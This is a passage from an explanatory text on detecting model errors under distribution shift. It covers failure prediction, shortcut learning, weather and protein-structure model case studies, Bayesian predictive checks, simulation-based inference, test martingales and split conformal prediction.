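| Unfamiliar input | A harmless mole beside an ink mark, labelled benign (70) | A harmless mole beside an ink mark, labelled malignant (30) |

A perfect detector flags the 100 photographs with ink. If the classifier abstains on all of them, it avoids 30 errors but withholds 70 right answers, and it still makes 45 errors on the others. Selective risk falls only from 7.5% to 5%. Detecting wrong answers is a separate task called *failure prediction*. The detector has an AUROC of 1 for finding photographs with ink but only 0.66 for finding wrong answers.

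### When the outcomes change but the inputs do not

When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, most predictions can be wrong even if every input is familiar. After a city lowers its speed limits, for example, a navigation app may underestimate travel times on familiar routes. A check that uses only the inputs cannot detect this kind of error, because the inputs are the same as before the change.

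Let p(x) be the probability of input x before the change and q(x) its probability afterwards, and suppose the two are equal for every x. Let s(x) be any warning score that the system computes from the input. This covers the model's confidence, the distance to the training data and the disagreement within an ensemble, because all of these depend only on x once training has ended. The system raises a warning when s(x) is above a threshold t. The share of inputs with a warning after the change is

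Σ_x q(x) · 1[s(x) > t] = Σ_x p(x) · 1[s(x) > t],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the share of inputs with a warning before the change. The two shares are equal at every threshold, so the score's AUROC for telling new cases from old ones is 0.5.

This calculation doesn't use the outcomes, so they can change by any amount without affecting the result. If a two-class model is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence and every outcome then flips, its accuracy falls to 10% while its confidence stays at 90%. Collecting more inputs doesn't help detect the change, because if the inputs are independent, any statistic of 1,000 of them has the same distribution before and after it.

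In practice the inputs often change a little as well. For example, some drivers may choose other routes under the new limits. A detector can then do only slightly better than guessing. Its warning rate can rise by no more than the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any set of inputs. If this distance is 0.02, a detector that used to flag 5% of single inputs will flag at most 7% after the change.

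Besides comparing predictions with actual outcomes, a developer can give the model an input that records the change. If the app also receives the speed limit on each road, the new limits appear as unusual input values that a detector can flag.

### How shortcuts lead to confident errors

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature, such as the background of an animal photograph, that predicts the outcome in the training data but isn't part of the true rule. This can make an unusual case look familiar to the model.

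Suppose the skin classifier's training photographs did include ink, and 95% of the marked lesions were malignant because doctors mostly marked suspected cancers. A classifier that relies on the ink will label marked lesions malignant with about 95% confidence. If a new clinic marks every lesion and only 10% are malignant, the classifier will still be about 95% confident but right only 10% of the time.

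The usual warning signals are unlikely to help. The harmless mole's features resemble those of the marked cancers in the training data, so its distance to the malignant class is small. If all members of an ensemble learned the same shortcut, they agree on the wrong answer. A monitor could detect that more photographs than usual contain ink, but no single photograph would look strange. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which real image artefacts led to predictions as confident as those for ordinary inputs. The paper points out that artefacts that correlate with one class are therefore harder to detect.

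### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a weather model trained only on weaker tropical cyclones could forecast the strongest ones. The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days.

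The researchers trained FourCastNet on five versions of the global weather record from 1979 to 2015. The first was the full record. The second left out every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. The third left out the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong storms. The last two left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each version, each from different starting weights, and each of the 25 took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

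The test set contained 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa (roughly Category 5). For each storm, the researchers ran each version's five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per version.

Hurricane Lee, which strengthened rapidly in 2023, is a typical example. Almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full record or with random removals had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. In all 255 runs, the networks trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, none of these networks' forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. The smaller training set didn't cause these failures, since the networks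 trained with random removals succeeded.

The networks trained without strong storms had similar errors to those trained on the full record when forecasting global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also forecast the tracks of strong storms about as well, so a developer who checked only average skill would have had no reason to doubt them.

Sun and colleagues conclude that nothing in the forecasts showed they were wrong. FourCastNet doesn't output a confidence score, and their results also count against using agreement between forecasts or a physics check instead. Agreement would have been falsely reassuring for Hurricane Lee, since all 255 runs made the same mistake about its first days. The physics check tests whether the force from the pressure difference nearly balances the forces due to rotation, as it does in a real cyclone. Within about 200 kilometres of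 the centre, the accurate forecasts from the full record broke this balance about as badly as the inaccurate ones.

The researchers didn't test a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One might have flagged the forecasts that started after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, because the training data contained no tropical storms that strong. It would probably have missed the forecasts that started a day earlier, when the storm was still within the training range. Those forecasts levelled off at about 980 hPa while the storm's actual pressure kept falling, so even the later states that the network fed back to itself were close to its training data.

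The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, they matched the full-record networks on 3 of 13 storms. This supports the earlier point that a local record may not be new to a global model.

The record without strong tropical storms still contained many storms at higher latitudes with pressures just as low, but they didn't help with this transfer. Temperature differences between air masses drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. A detector that only checked whether the pressure fell within the global training range would have classified a Category 5 cyclone as familiar.

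The experiment tested one model on one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in newer models that learn in a similar way, but they haven't shown it. The finding may not hold for all extremes, since learned models beat the leading physics-based ensemble in later results on record heat.

### Altering the place where a molecule binds

*Co-folding models* predict the joint shape of a protein and a small molecule bound to it, the *ligand*. Unlike FourCastNet, they also give confidence scores. The best-known, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Users usually treat a score above 70 as high and above 90 as very high.

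In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models on the protein CDK2 and ATP, a small molecule that binds to it. In three separate tests, they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. Glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, filled the pocket where ATP binds. Amino acids with properties opposite to the originals turned attraction into repulsion. All four models left ATP in roughly the same position after the glycine change. With phenylalanine or the opposite amino acids, most predictions still put ATP in or near the original pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

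Not all of these predictions are clearly wrong. The researchers ran physics-based simulations of how often ATP would stay bound.

| Binding site | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Opposite properties | 0.00 |

With the change to glycine, ATP could still be bound much of the time, so a prediction that leaves it in place is defensible. With the other two changes, that prediction is very unlikely to be right, although nobody has checked this in a laboratory. Memorising the exact complex can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because three of the four behaved the same way on MEK1, a protein bound to an inhibitor that was not in their training data.

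The researchers then altered 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model, on each. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the predicted ligand was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in the original complex in 78% of cases before any change, and in 42% to 52% afterwards, depending on the kind of change. The share after the changes was similar at other confidence levels. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to some of the changes, but a high score wasn't evidence that it had.

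In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer reasonably objected that the score did give a warning in the first case studies, since confidence was above 90 for the original complexes and below 90 after the changes. Masters and colleagues replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unaltered complexes scored above 90, although AlphaFold 3 predicted about 80% of them correctly. A cutoff of 90 would therefore reject most of the correct predictions. The drop in confidence is more useful to someone who can also run the original protein, because a user who only has the altered one can't tell whether a score of 85 is lower than it should be.

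Masters and colleagues suggest that part of the problem arises before the network makes its prediction. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and known structures and use the results as inputs. Changing 11 amino acids barely changes the search results, so most of the information that reaches the network stays the same. This can't be the only cause, because the researchers report that Chai-1 makes the same mistakes without using the related sequences.

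Another reviewer pointed out that developers built these models for proteins and ligands already known to bind. The altered complexes then resemble new-class shift, because the right answer may be that the protein and ligand don't bind, but the model can only place the ligand somewhere and has no direct way to output that answer.

*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, extends the test to 200 whole proteins, including some that switch between two shapes. AlphaFold 3's predicted structures stayed the same when up to 40% of a protein's amino acids were replaced, even if the replacements were meant to destabilise it, and when up to 10% were deleted. Predictions from ESMFold, another structure predictor, changed more.

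In this study, AlphaFold 3's confidence depended on how good a template the training set contained rather than on how accurate the prediction was. Selecting by this score found the most accurate of several candidate structures at most 35% of the time. If there were five candidates, AlphaFold 3's default, picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* gives the same limits of 40% and 10% and reports that the confidence scores also stayed largely unchanged.

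Confidence is more useful for catching another kind of error, in which AlphaFold 3 predicts an orderly shape for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. According to *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), these invented shapes usually have confidence scores well below 50.

### Where the confidence score was informative

The most favourable evidence for these scores comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), which used 551 unpublished ligands of Mac1, a part of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. All the ligands bind Mac1, and the researchers had determined the structures by X-ray crystallography. For 489 of them, the data were clear enough to judge a prediction. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms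 of the true position, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, an older physics-inspired program, placed 40%.

The confidence scores of all three co-folding models separated correct predicted ligand positions from wrong ones fairly well, each with an AUROC of about 0.75. Neither the accuracy of the positions nor the performance of the scores depended strongly on how much a ligand resembled those in the training data. A model could therefore predict an unfamiliar ligand's position correctly and still give a useful confidence score. The protein was familiar, however, because up to 326 Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoffs.

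Some wrong predictions still received high confidence scores. All the programs misplaced a ligand called AVI-4225, yet AlphaFold 3 gave it a score of 86.4 and Chai-1 gave it 0.91 out of 1. The models placed the end of the molecule that resembles a common binding partner well, but they pointed the other end, which is attached by a flexible link, in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues attribute the high scores to the familiar end.

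Confidence was much less useful for deciding whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on molecules that earlier projects had selected by docking and then tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. The table compares AlphaFold 3's confidence with the DOCK3.7 score.

| Task | AUROC of AlphaFold 3 confidence | AUROC of DOCK3.7 score |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong position, Mac1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |
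| Binds or not, σ₂ receptor | 0.561 | 0.788 |
| Binds or not, AmpC β-lactamase | 0.605 | 0.765 |
| Binds or not, dopamine D4 receptor | 0.464 | about 0.71 |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours docking, because the molecules were selected by docking. But that doesn't explain why AlphaFold 3's confidence was slightly worse than guessing on the dopamine receptor. A more likely reason is that the score estimates how accurate a molecule's predicted position is, assuming that the molecule binds. Boltz-2 has a separate output for binding strength, which had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.84 on the same three proteins. That output was nearly useless for judging positions on Mac1, at 0.538. Anyone who wants a warning about a particular kind of error therefore has to check that the score estimates it.

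Comparing predictions from different programs can also warn of an error. On Mac1, the errors of AlphaFold 3 had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Chai-1, another co-folding model, and 0.45 with those of DOCK3.7, a docking program. Agreement between AlphaFold 3 and DOCK3.7 is therefore stronger evidence that a predicted position is right than agreement between AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1.

### Whether to answer or reject a shifted input

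An ink mark beside a mole doesn't change the diagnosis, so researchers disagree about what a classifier should do with a photograph that includes one. Some think it should generalise by learning to ignore the ink and give the right answer. Others think it should reject the photograph because it differs from the training data.

Anthony and colleagues take the second view. They trained skin classifiers on about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, and treated photographs with ink or colour charts as inputs to detect. They argue that developers can't list every artefact in advance and that hospital records often omit them, so developers can find them only by examining the image. They also report that such artefacts make the classifier less accurate.

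Most of the 40 detectors the researchers tested did significantly worse when an artefact's colour was unlike that of the region the classifier relies on. This challenges the common assumption that inputs become easier to detect as they look less like the training data. The Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, with an AUROC 31.5% higher than for black ink. The researchers also recoloured the charts digitally to rule out other differences between the photographs. They named the drop in performance the "invisible gorilla effect" after an experiment in which people counting the passes of a basketball team in white often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

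The proposed explanation is that colour varies a lot in the training photographs. The Mahalanobis distance divides each squared shift by the variance in that direction, so a shift of 3 units adds 36 to the squared distance where the variance is 0.25, but only 1 where it is 9. If black ink mostly moves the features in high-variance directions, the distance hardly changes. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the effect for several detectors.

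The finding also supports the opposing view. A system that rejects photographs with red ink and accepts those with black ink decides partly by ink colour, which makes sense only if red ink also causes more errors. Rejecting every marked photograph would be more consistent, but it would withhold answers that are often correct.

The two aims can also conflict in training. A network that has learned to ignore ink may remove it from its features, so a detector that uses those features can't find it. Running the detector on a separate network avoids this problem. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to be uncertain on unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy under input shift.

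With the penalties used earlier (5 for an error and 1 for an abstention), answering the 100 marked photographs at a 30% error rate has a total penalty of 150, compared with 100 for rejecting them all. If training on some marked photographs cut the error rate to 10%, the penalty for answering would fall to 50, making it the better choice. The two options are equal at an error rate of 20%. Measuring the error rate requires labelled photographs with ink, so the calculation doesn't cover artefacts that nobody has anticipated. For those, rejection is the safer default when errors are dangerous.

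A model can't generalise to an input if none of its possible answers is correct. Anthony and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts metal nuts into undamaged, bent, flipped and scratched. An ink mark on a nut is itself a defect, and none of the four classes describes it. More training on the same classes can't fix this, so the developer should make the classifier reject the nut or add a fifth class. A detector may flag both the marked nut and the marked mole, so the developer has to decide for each whether the classifier should still give an answer.

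## Checking predictions against the observed data

A score computed only from the inputs can't reveal that the outcomes have changed, so someone also has to compare the model's predictions with what happened. The simplest comparison is the *residual*, the observed value minus the predicted one.

If a navigation app predicts 30 minutes and the trip takes 34, the residual is +4 minutes. This means little if such trips usually vary by 5 minutes. But the average residual of 100 independent trips would vary by only about 0.5 minutes, so an average of +4 is eight standard deviations from zero. If a model fits, its residuals should scatter around zero no matter which variable they are plotted against. If they are mostly positive on Mondays or grow with the length of the trip, the model has missed a pattern.

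### The predictive check, step by step

Whether a residual is large depends on how much variation the model predicts. A *predictive check* takes this into account by comparing the real data with data simulated from the model.

Suppose an ambulance station receives 11 calls in one day. A check of that day has four steps.

1. Fit the model to past data. Here the fitted model predicts an average of 4 calls a day, with daily counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a constant rate.
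2. Simulate many days from the fitted model.
3. Choose a statistic, which is a number that summarizes the data. Here it is the day's count.
4. Find the share of simulated days on which the statistic is at least as high as the observed value. For 11 calls, this share is about 0.003.

This share is called a *p-value*. A value of 0.003 means that either something rare happened or the model doesn't fit. This interpretation applies only to a day chosen in advance, because over a year even a correct model has about a 65% chance of producing at least one day with 11 or more calls. Someone who picks the busiest day of the year should therefore compare it with the busiest days of simulated years.

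The statistic determines which faults the check can find. Suppose 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11 calls arrive over the next ten days.

| Statistic | Observed | Share of simulated ten-day periods at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls a day | 4 | 0.52 |
| Busiest day | 11 | 0.03 |
| Days without calls | 2 | 0.01 |

The average number of accidents matches the prediction perfectly, so checking only the average would not reveal a problem. But the counts vary more than the model allows, perhaps because icy roads cause several accidents at once.

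In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks find a fault. They built 200 statistical programs with known faults, such as using a Poisson model for counts that vary more than the model allows. All the programs ran, so ordinary software tests found none of the faults. They combined predictive checks of the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros with tests of the fitting procedure. The combination flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 2% of the correct ones. Comparing each program's predictions with those of a few standard models raised the detection rate to 78%.

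A passed check is weak evidence that a model is right. More than a fifth of the faults went unnoticed, even though the researchers had planted well-known kinds. One of the hardest to catch was a wrong formula connecting the inputs to the predicted average. The checks found only 26% of these faults, even with the correct program available for comparison, because the faulty model often still matched the data's mean and spread.

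### When the prior conflicts with the data

In a Bayesian model, the call rate has a prior distribution before the data are observed and a posterior distribution afterwards. A *posterior predictive check* simulates each dataset using a rate drawn from the posterior. A *prior predictive check* uses rates drawn from the prior instead, so it tests the assumptions made before fitting.

Suppose an expert expects a station to receive about 4 calls a day, and the prior is a gamma distribution, the usual choice for a Poisson rate, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The station then receives 90 calls in ten days. Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. This estimate is far from both the expert's 4 and the observed average of 9, yet its standard deviation is no larger than the prior's.

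This is *prior-data conflict*. In *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) distinguish it from a fault in the likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of the data for each parameter value. Here a Poisson distribution with a rate of 9 might describe the counts well, in which case only the prior is wrong. Wang et al. propose repeating the analysis with a range of priors to show how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

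A prior check detects the conflict easily. The prior predicts about 40 calls in ten days with a standard deviation of 8, so 90 calls is about six standard deviations too high. In a posterior check, 90 is only 3.4 standard deviations too high, because the data have already moved the estimate towards 9 calls a day. After 1,000 days with an average of 9 calls, the posterior mean would be 8.9 and a posterior check of the average would show no conflict. By then the prior would hardly affect the estimate.

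### Why reusing the data hides faults

Posterior checks usually compare the model with the same data used to fit it. A Poisson model fitted to the ten uneven days above has a rate of 4, equal to the observed average, so a check of the average will pass however badly the model fits in other ways.

The busiest day also looks less unusual because it has raised the fitted rate. The other nine days average 3.2 calls, and at that rate the probability of 11 or more is about 0.0005. Including the busiest day in the fit raises this probability more than fivefold, to 0.003.

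If a model is correct, an accurate p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that posterior predictive p-values instead tend to cluster around 0.5. This makes the check conservative. It rarely flags a correct model, but it also misses many wrong ones.

One solution is to fit the model to part of the data and check it on the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proves that this gives accurate p-values under certain assumptions. In its experiments, the holdout check also detected wrong models more often than posterior checks did, even after the posterior checks' p-values were corrected. But *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* points out that fitting the model to less data may make faults harder to detect, which matters most for small datasets.

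Independent data to hold out can also be hard to find. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, where they use the travel times of seismic waves to map the ground below. Their measurements depend strongly on each other, so they fit the model to all the data in two ways. One fit is the ordinary posterior, and the other can blend several parameter values if the blend predicts the data better.

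With a correct model and enough data, both fits converge to the same value. For the ambulance station, a mix of quiet days with 2 calls and busy days with 8 may predict the counts better than any single rate. The two fits would then differ, a sign that the model is wrong. In the seismic study, plots of the two fits distinguished a correct model from models that placed the sensors wrongly.

### Networks trained on simulations

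Scientists often use a simulator to model a process whose likelihood they can't calculate. In their practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) give the example of throwing a ball. Their simulator takes the angle of a throw and returns its distance, with random wind and measurement error. To infer the angle from the distance, they simulate many throws and train a neural network on the results. For any distance, the network returns a posterior distribution over angles. A throw of 13 metres, for instance, could come from a low or a high angle.

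Real data may differ from anything the simulator produces, and researchers call this difference the *simulation gap*. Suppose no simulated throw goes beyond 18 metres, but a stronger person throws the ball 25 metres. No angle in the simulator can produce this distance, yet the network still returns a distribution over angles, and the distribution may be narrow.

*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for training such networks, compares this with the slower Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). If MCMC converges, its answer follows from Bayes' rule for the assumed model. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that even when the model is wrong, the estimate approaches the parameter values that bring the model closest to the real process.

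A network learns to approximate Bayes' rule only for data like the simulations it was trained on. This is why the network Mishra and colleagues tested could give falsely certain results for data far from its training data.

Either the simulator or the network can therefore be at fault, and each test below covers only some of the possibilities.

| Test | What it compares | What a failure can mean |
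|---|---|---|
| Calibration on simulations | The network's answers and the known parameters of new simulations | The network is badly trained |
| Typicality | The real data and the simulated data | There is a simulation gap |
| Predictive check | The real data and new simulations based on the network's answer | The simulator or the network is wrong |
| Self-consistency | The network's answer and Bayes' rule | The network is wrong for this input |

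Thiele (2026) points out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* that calibration on simulations never uses the real data, so it can't show whether the simulator is wrong. A network can be perfectly calibrated on simulations and still fail on the 25-metre throw.

*Typicality* tests check whether the real data look like the simulated data. For a single number such as distance, a histogram is enough. For larger datasets, Kühmichel and colleagues measure how far the network's few summary numbers for the real data are from those for the simulated data, for example with the Mahalanobis distance. This test can miss differences that the summaries leave out, and it may flag differences that have little effect on the answer.

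*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) looks for signs that a simulation gap is affecting the estimates. Two such signs appeared in an earlier analysis of how galaxies cluster. The networks gave biased estimates when tested on data from other simulators, and networks with similar validation losses gave quite different answers for the real galaxies.

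A predictive check draws angles from the network's answer, runs the simulator with them and compares the simulated distances with the real one. In the example, none of the simulated throws gets near 25 metres, so the check fails. Deistler and colleagues warn that a network can pass this check even if its uncertainty is far too small. If it gives only the single best-fitting angle, the simulated wind may still spread the throws enough to match the data. A failed check could come from either a badly trained network or a wrong simulator. If the network passes a calibration check on simulations but the real data fail a typicality check, a simulation gap is the more likely explanation.

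*Self-consistency* tests check whether the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, is the same for every parameter value, as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the call rate is either 4 or 6 with equal prior probability, and 7 calls arrive. The likelihood is 0.060 for a rate of 4 and 0.138 for a rate of 6, so the correct posterior probabilities are about 30% and 70%. The ratio is about 0.099 for both rates. If a network returns 10% and 90% instead, the ratios are 0.30 and 0.08, so the error is detectable without knowing the true rate.

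Mishra and colleagues' second loss term pushes these ratios towards equality. They also tested it on data about air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The ordinary network gave inaccurate estimates for many countries. After extra training on unlabelled data from eight of the countries, its estimates closely matched those of a standard MCMC program for all but one. In a test with a simulated neuron, the extra training reduced the bias of predictions for almost all of 1,000 datasets from outside the original simulations.

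The method works best when the likelihood can be calculated exactly. The gains were smaller when a second network had to estimate it, and the outputs of the two networks can be consistent with each other even when both are wrong. Self-consistency only brings the network closer to the correct answer for the assumed model. If that model is wrong, the answer may still be misleading, so the method doesn't replace a predictive check.

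### A running bet against the model

A model that fits today may stop fitting next month, but repeating a predictive check every day would eventually cause a false alarm. With a cutoff of 0.05, a correct model would fail the check on about one day in 20, and almost certainly at least once in 100 days.

A *test martingale* avoids this by combining the evidence from all days into one running total. It works like a bet against the model with a starting stake of 1. If the model is right, the bet is fair, so the stake stays the same on average.

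For the ambulance station, the model predicts a rate of 4 calls a day, and the bet is on an alternative rate of 6. Each day, the stake is multiplied by P₆(k)/P₄(k) = e⁻² × 1.5ᵏ, where k is the number of calls that day and P₆(k) and P₄(k) are the probabilities of that number at the two rates. The stake grows on days with five or more calls and shrinks on quieter days. The bet is fair because the average factor under the model is Σ_k P₄(k) × P₆(k)/P₄(k) = Σ_k P₆(k) = 1.

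| Day | Calls | Factor | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.31 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.47 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.54 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.31 | 28.6 |

No single day is very surprising, since even 8 or more calls in a day have a probability of 0.05 under the model. But after four days the stake has grown to 28.6, which is strong evidence against a rate of 4 calls a day.

If the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. Suppose each bettor stops on reaching 20. The bet is fair, so the average stake can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of bettors reached 20, their stakes alone would bring the average above 1. In general, for any α between 0 and 1, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) credits this result to Jean Ville, who published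 it in 1939.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the alternative being right, but the speed of detection does. If the true rate rises to 6, the stake typically reaches 20 in about seven days. If it rises only to 5, this takes about 110 days. If it falls to 2, the stake shrinks and the alarm is very unlikely to go off, so the operator needs a second bet on lower rates.

A late change is also harder to detect. While the model is right, the stake typically shrinks by about 30% a day. After 100 such days it is so small that a rise to 6 calls would take about 94 days to detect instead of seven. The operator can start new bets regularly, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5%, the operator has to divide it among the bets, for example 2.5% for the first (an alarm at 40) and 1.25% for the next (an alarm at 80).

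### Drift alarms without a probability model

Many predictors don't give a probability for every outcome, so they provide no likelihood to bet with. A *conformal test martingale* uses ranks instead. Each case gets a score, such as the size of its residual, and its p-value is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

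The bet is that small p-values will be too common. One fair bet multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p) after each p-value p. A p-value of 0.04 increases the stake 2.5 times, while a p-value of 1 halves it. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row would raise a stake of 1 to about 39, past an alarm threshold of 20.

A change can become harder to detect if the monitor responds slowly, because the new scores join the pool used for comparison. Suppose the first 100 residuals are small and all later ones are large. The first large residual ranks at the top and gets a p-value of about 0.01. After 100 large residuals, the next one is similar to half the pool, and its p-value averages about 0.25. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination.

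Comparing each new score with a fixed set of old ones prevents this but invalidates the usual proof. If the old scores are unusually low by chance, new scores will keep looking high even though nothing has changed, and the stake can grow until it causes a false alarm. One method in that paper subtracts a penalty to allow for this error. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead adjusts the bets for the shared comparison set. It proves a limit on false alarms that holds for any betting strategy chosen in advance, though a poor strategy may take longer to detect a change.

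Some alarms in use have no proven limit on false alarms over unlimited time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors classifiers with many overlapping bets against one fixed reference set. It reports few false alarms on the data streams it tested but doesn't claim such a limit. An operator who runs such a monitor for longer than the tests lasted should measure the false-alarm rate again.

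An alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. To help narrow it down, *WATCH* (2025) adjusts the comparison for mild input shift so that this alone doesn't set off the alarm. When an alarm goes off, the method tries to distinguish a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes from inputs too far outside the earlier data for any adjustment. A changed relationship requires new outcomes for familiar inputs, while extreme input shift requires data from the new conditions.

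Late outcomes can also delay an alarm. If a skin clinic waits six weeks for biopsy results, a monitor based on errors can't detect a problem any sooner. Monitoring the inputs gives earlier warning, but only of input shift. Some outcomes may never arrive, because doctors rarely biopsy lesions that the classifier labels benign. The monitor would then miss most of the cancers the classifier overlooked unless the clinic also rechecks a random sample of cleared patients.

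## Setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A developer who tries many thresholds on a labelled sample and keeps one with a 5% error rate may see more errors on new cases. The sample is finite, and the chosen threshold probably looked good partly by luck. Some statistical methods account for both problems and put a provable limit on the error rate. Setting a threshold by how bad an error is compared with an abstention requires accurate probabilities, but these methods work with any score. They do assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones.

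### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers and limits how often the set omits the right one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s. The most common version, *split* conformal prediction, needs labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on. The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), with 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target as an example.

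1. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), which is higher when the answer y fits the input x less well. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the softmax probability of y.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the 99 calibration cases, and sort the scores.
3. Take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off q. In general, for n cases and an error target α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
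4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short version. If there are no ties, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when this score is at most q, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

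The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model or a random score still gives 90% coverage, but the sets become so large that they are useless. (Coverage here means how often the set contains the right answer, not how often the model answers.)

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With one sample of 99 cases, the true coverage is usually between about 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to 88% to 92%.

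### Using the set as a signal

A set with one class is a normal answer. With a cut-off of 0.7, probabilities of 50% for cat, 49% for dog and 1% for fox give a set containing cat and dog, so the system could ask a person to choose. If four classes each have 25%, the set is empty because no class fits as well as correct answers usually do, and the system can abstain.

An empty set doesn't always mean something is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right 97% of the time, the target is 90% coverage and no set has more than one class. The method then leaves out the right answer in about 10% of cases, although the classifier is wrong in only 3%. At least 70% of the empty sets would therefore occur in cases where the classifier was right. A stricter target, such as 97% coverage, would avoid most of these empty sets.

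A single-class set can also be wrong without warning. The cat-or-dog classifier that gives a truck a 95% probability of being a cat returns a set containing only "cat". The guarantee doesn't cover the truck, because no calibration case resembled it.

Developers can apply the same steps to a score that depends only on the input, such as its distance from the training data. The resulting detector flags at most 10% of familiar inputs on average, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs it misses. Angelopoulos and Bates tried this with a model that scores online comments for toxicity. With false alarms limited to 10%, the detector flagged 70% of the toxic comments.

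For a predictor that returns a number, the score can be the size of the residual. If the 90th smallest residual among 99 trips is 8 minutes, a prediction of 30 minutes becomes a range from 22 to 38 minutes. Every trip then gets a range of the same width, so the width doesn't show which trips are difficult to predict. Dividing each residual by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble, makes the range wider for trips where that estimate is higher.

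### Limiting the errors among released answers

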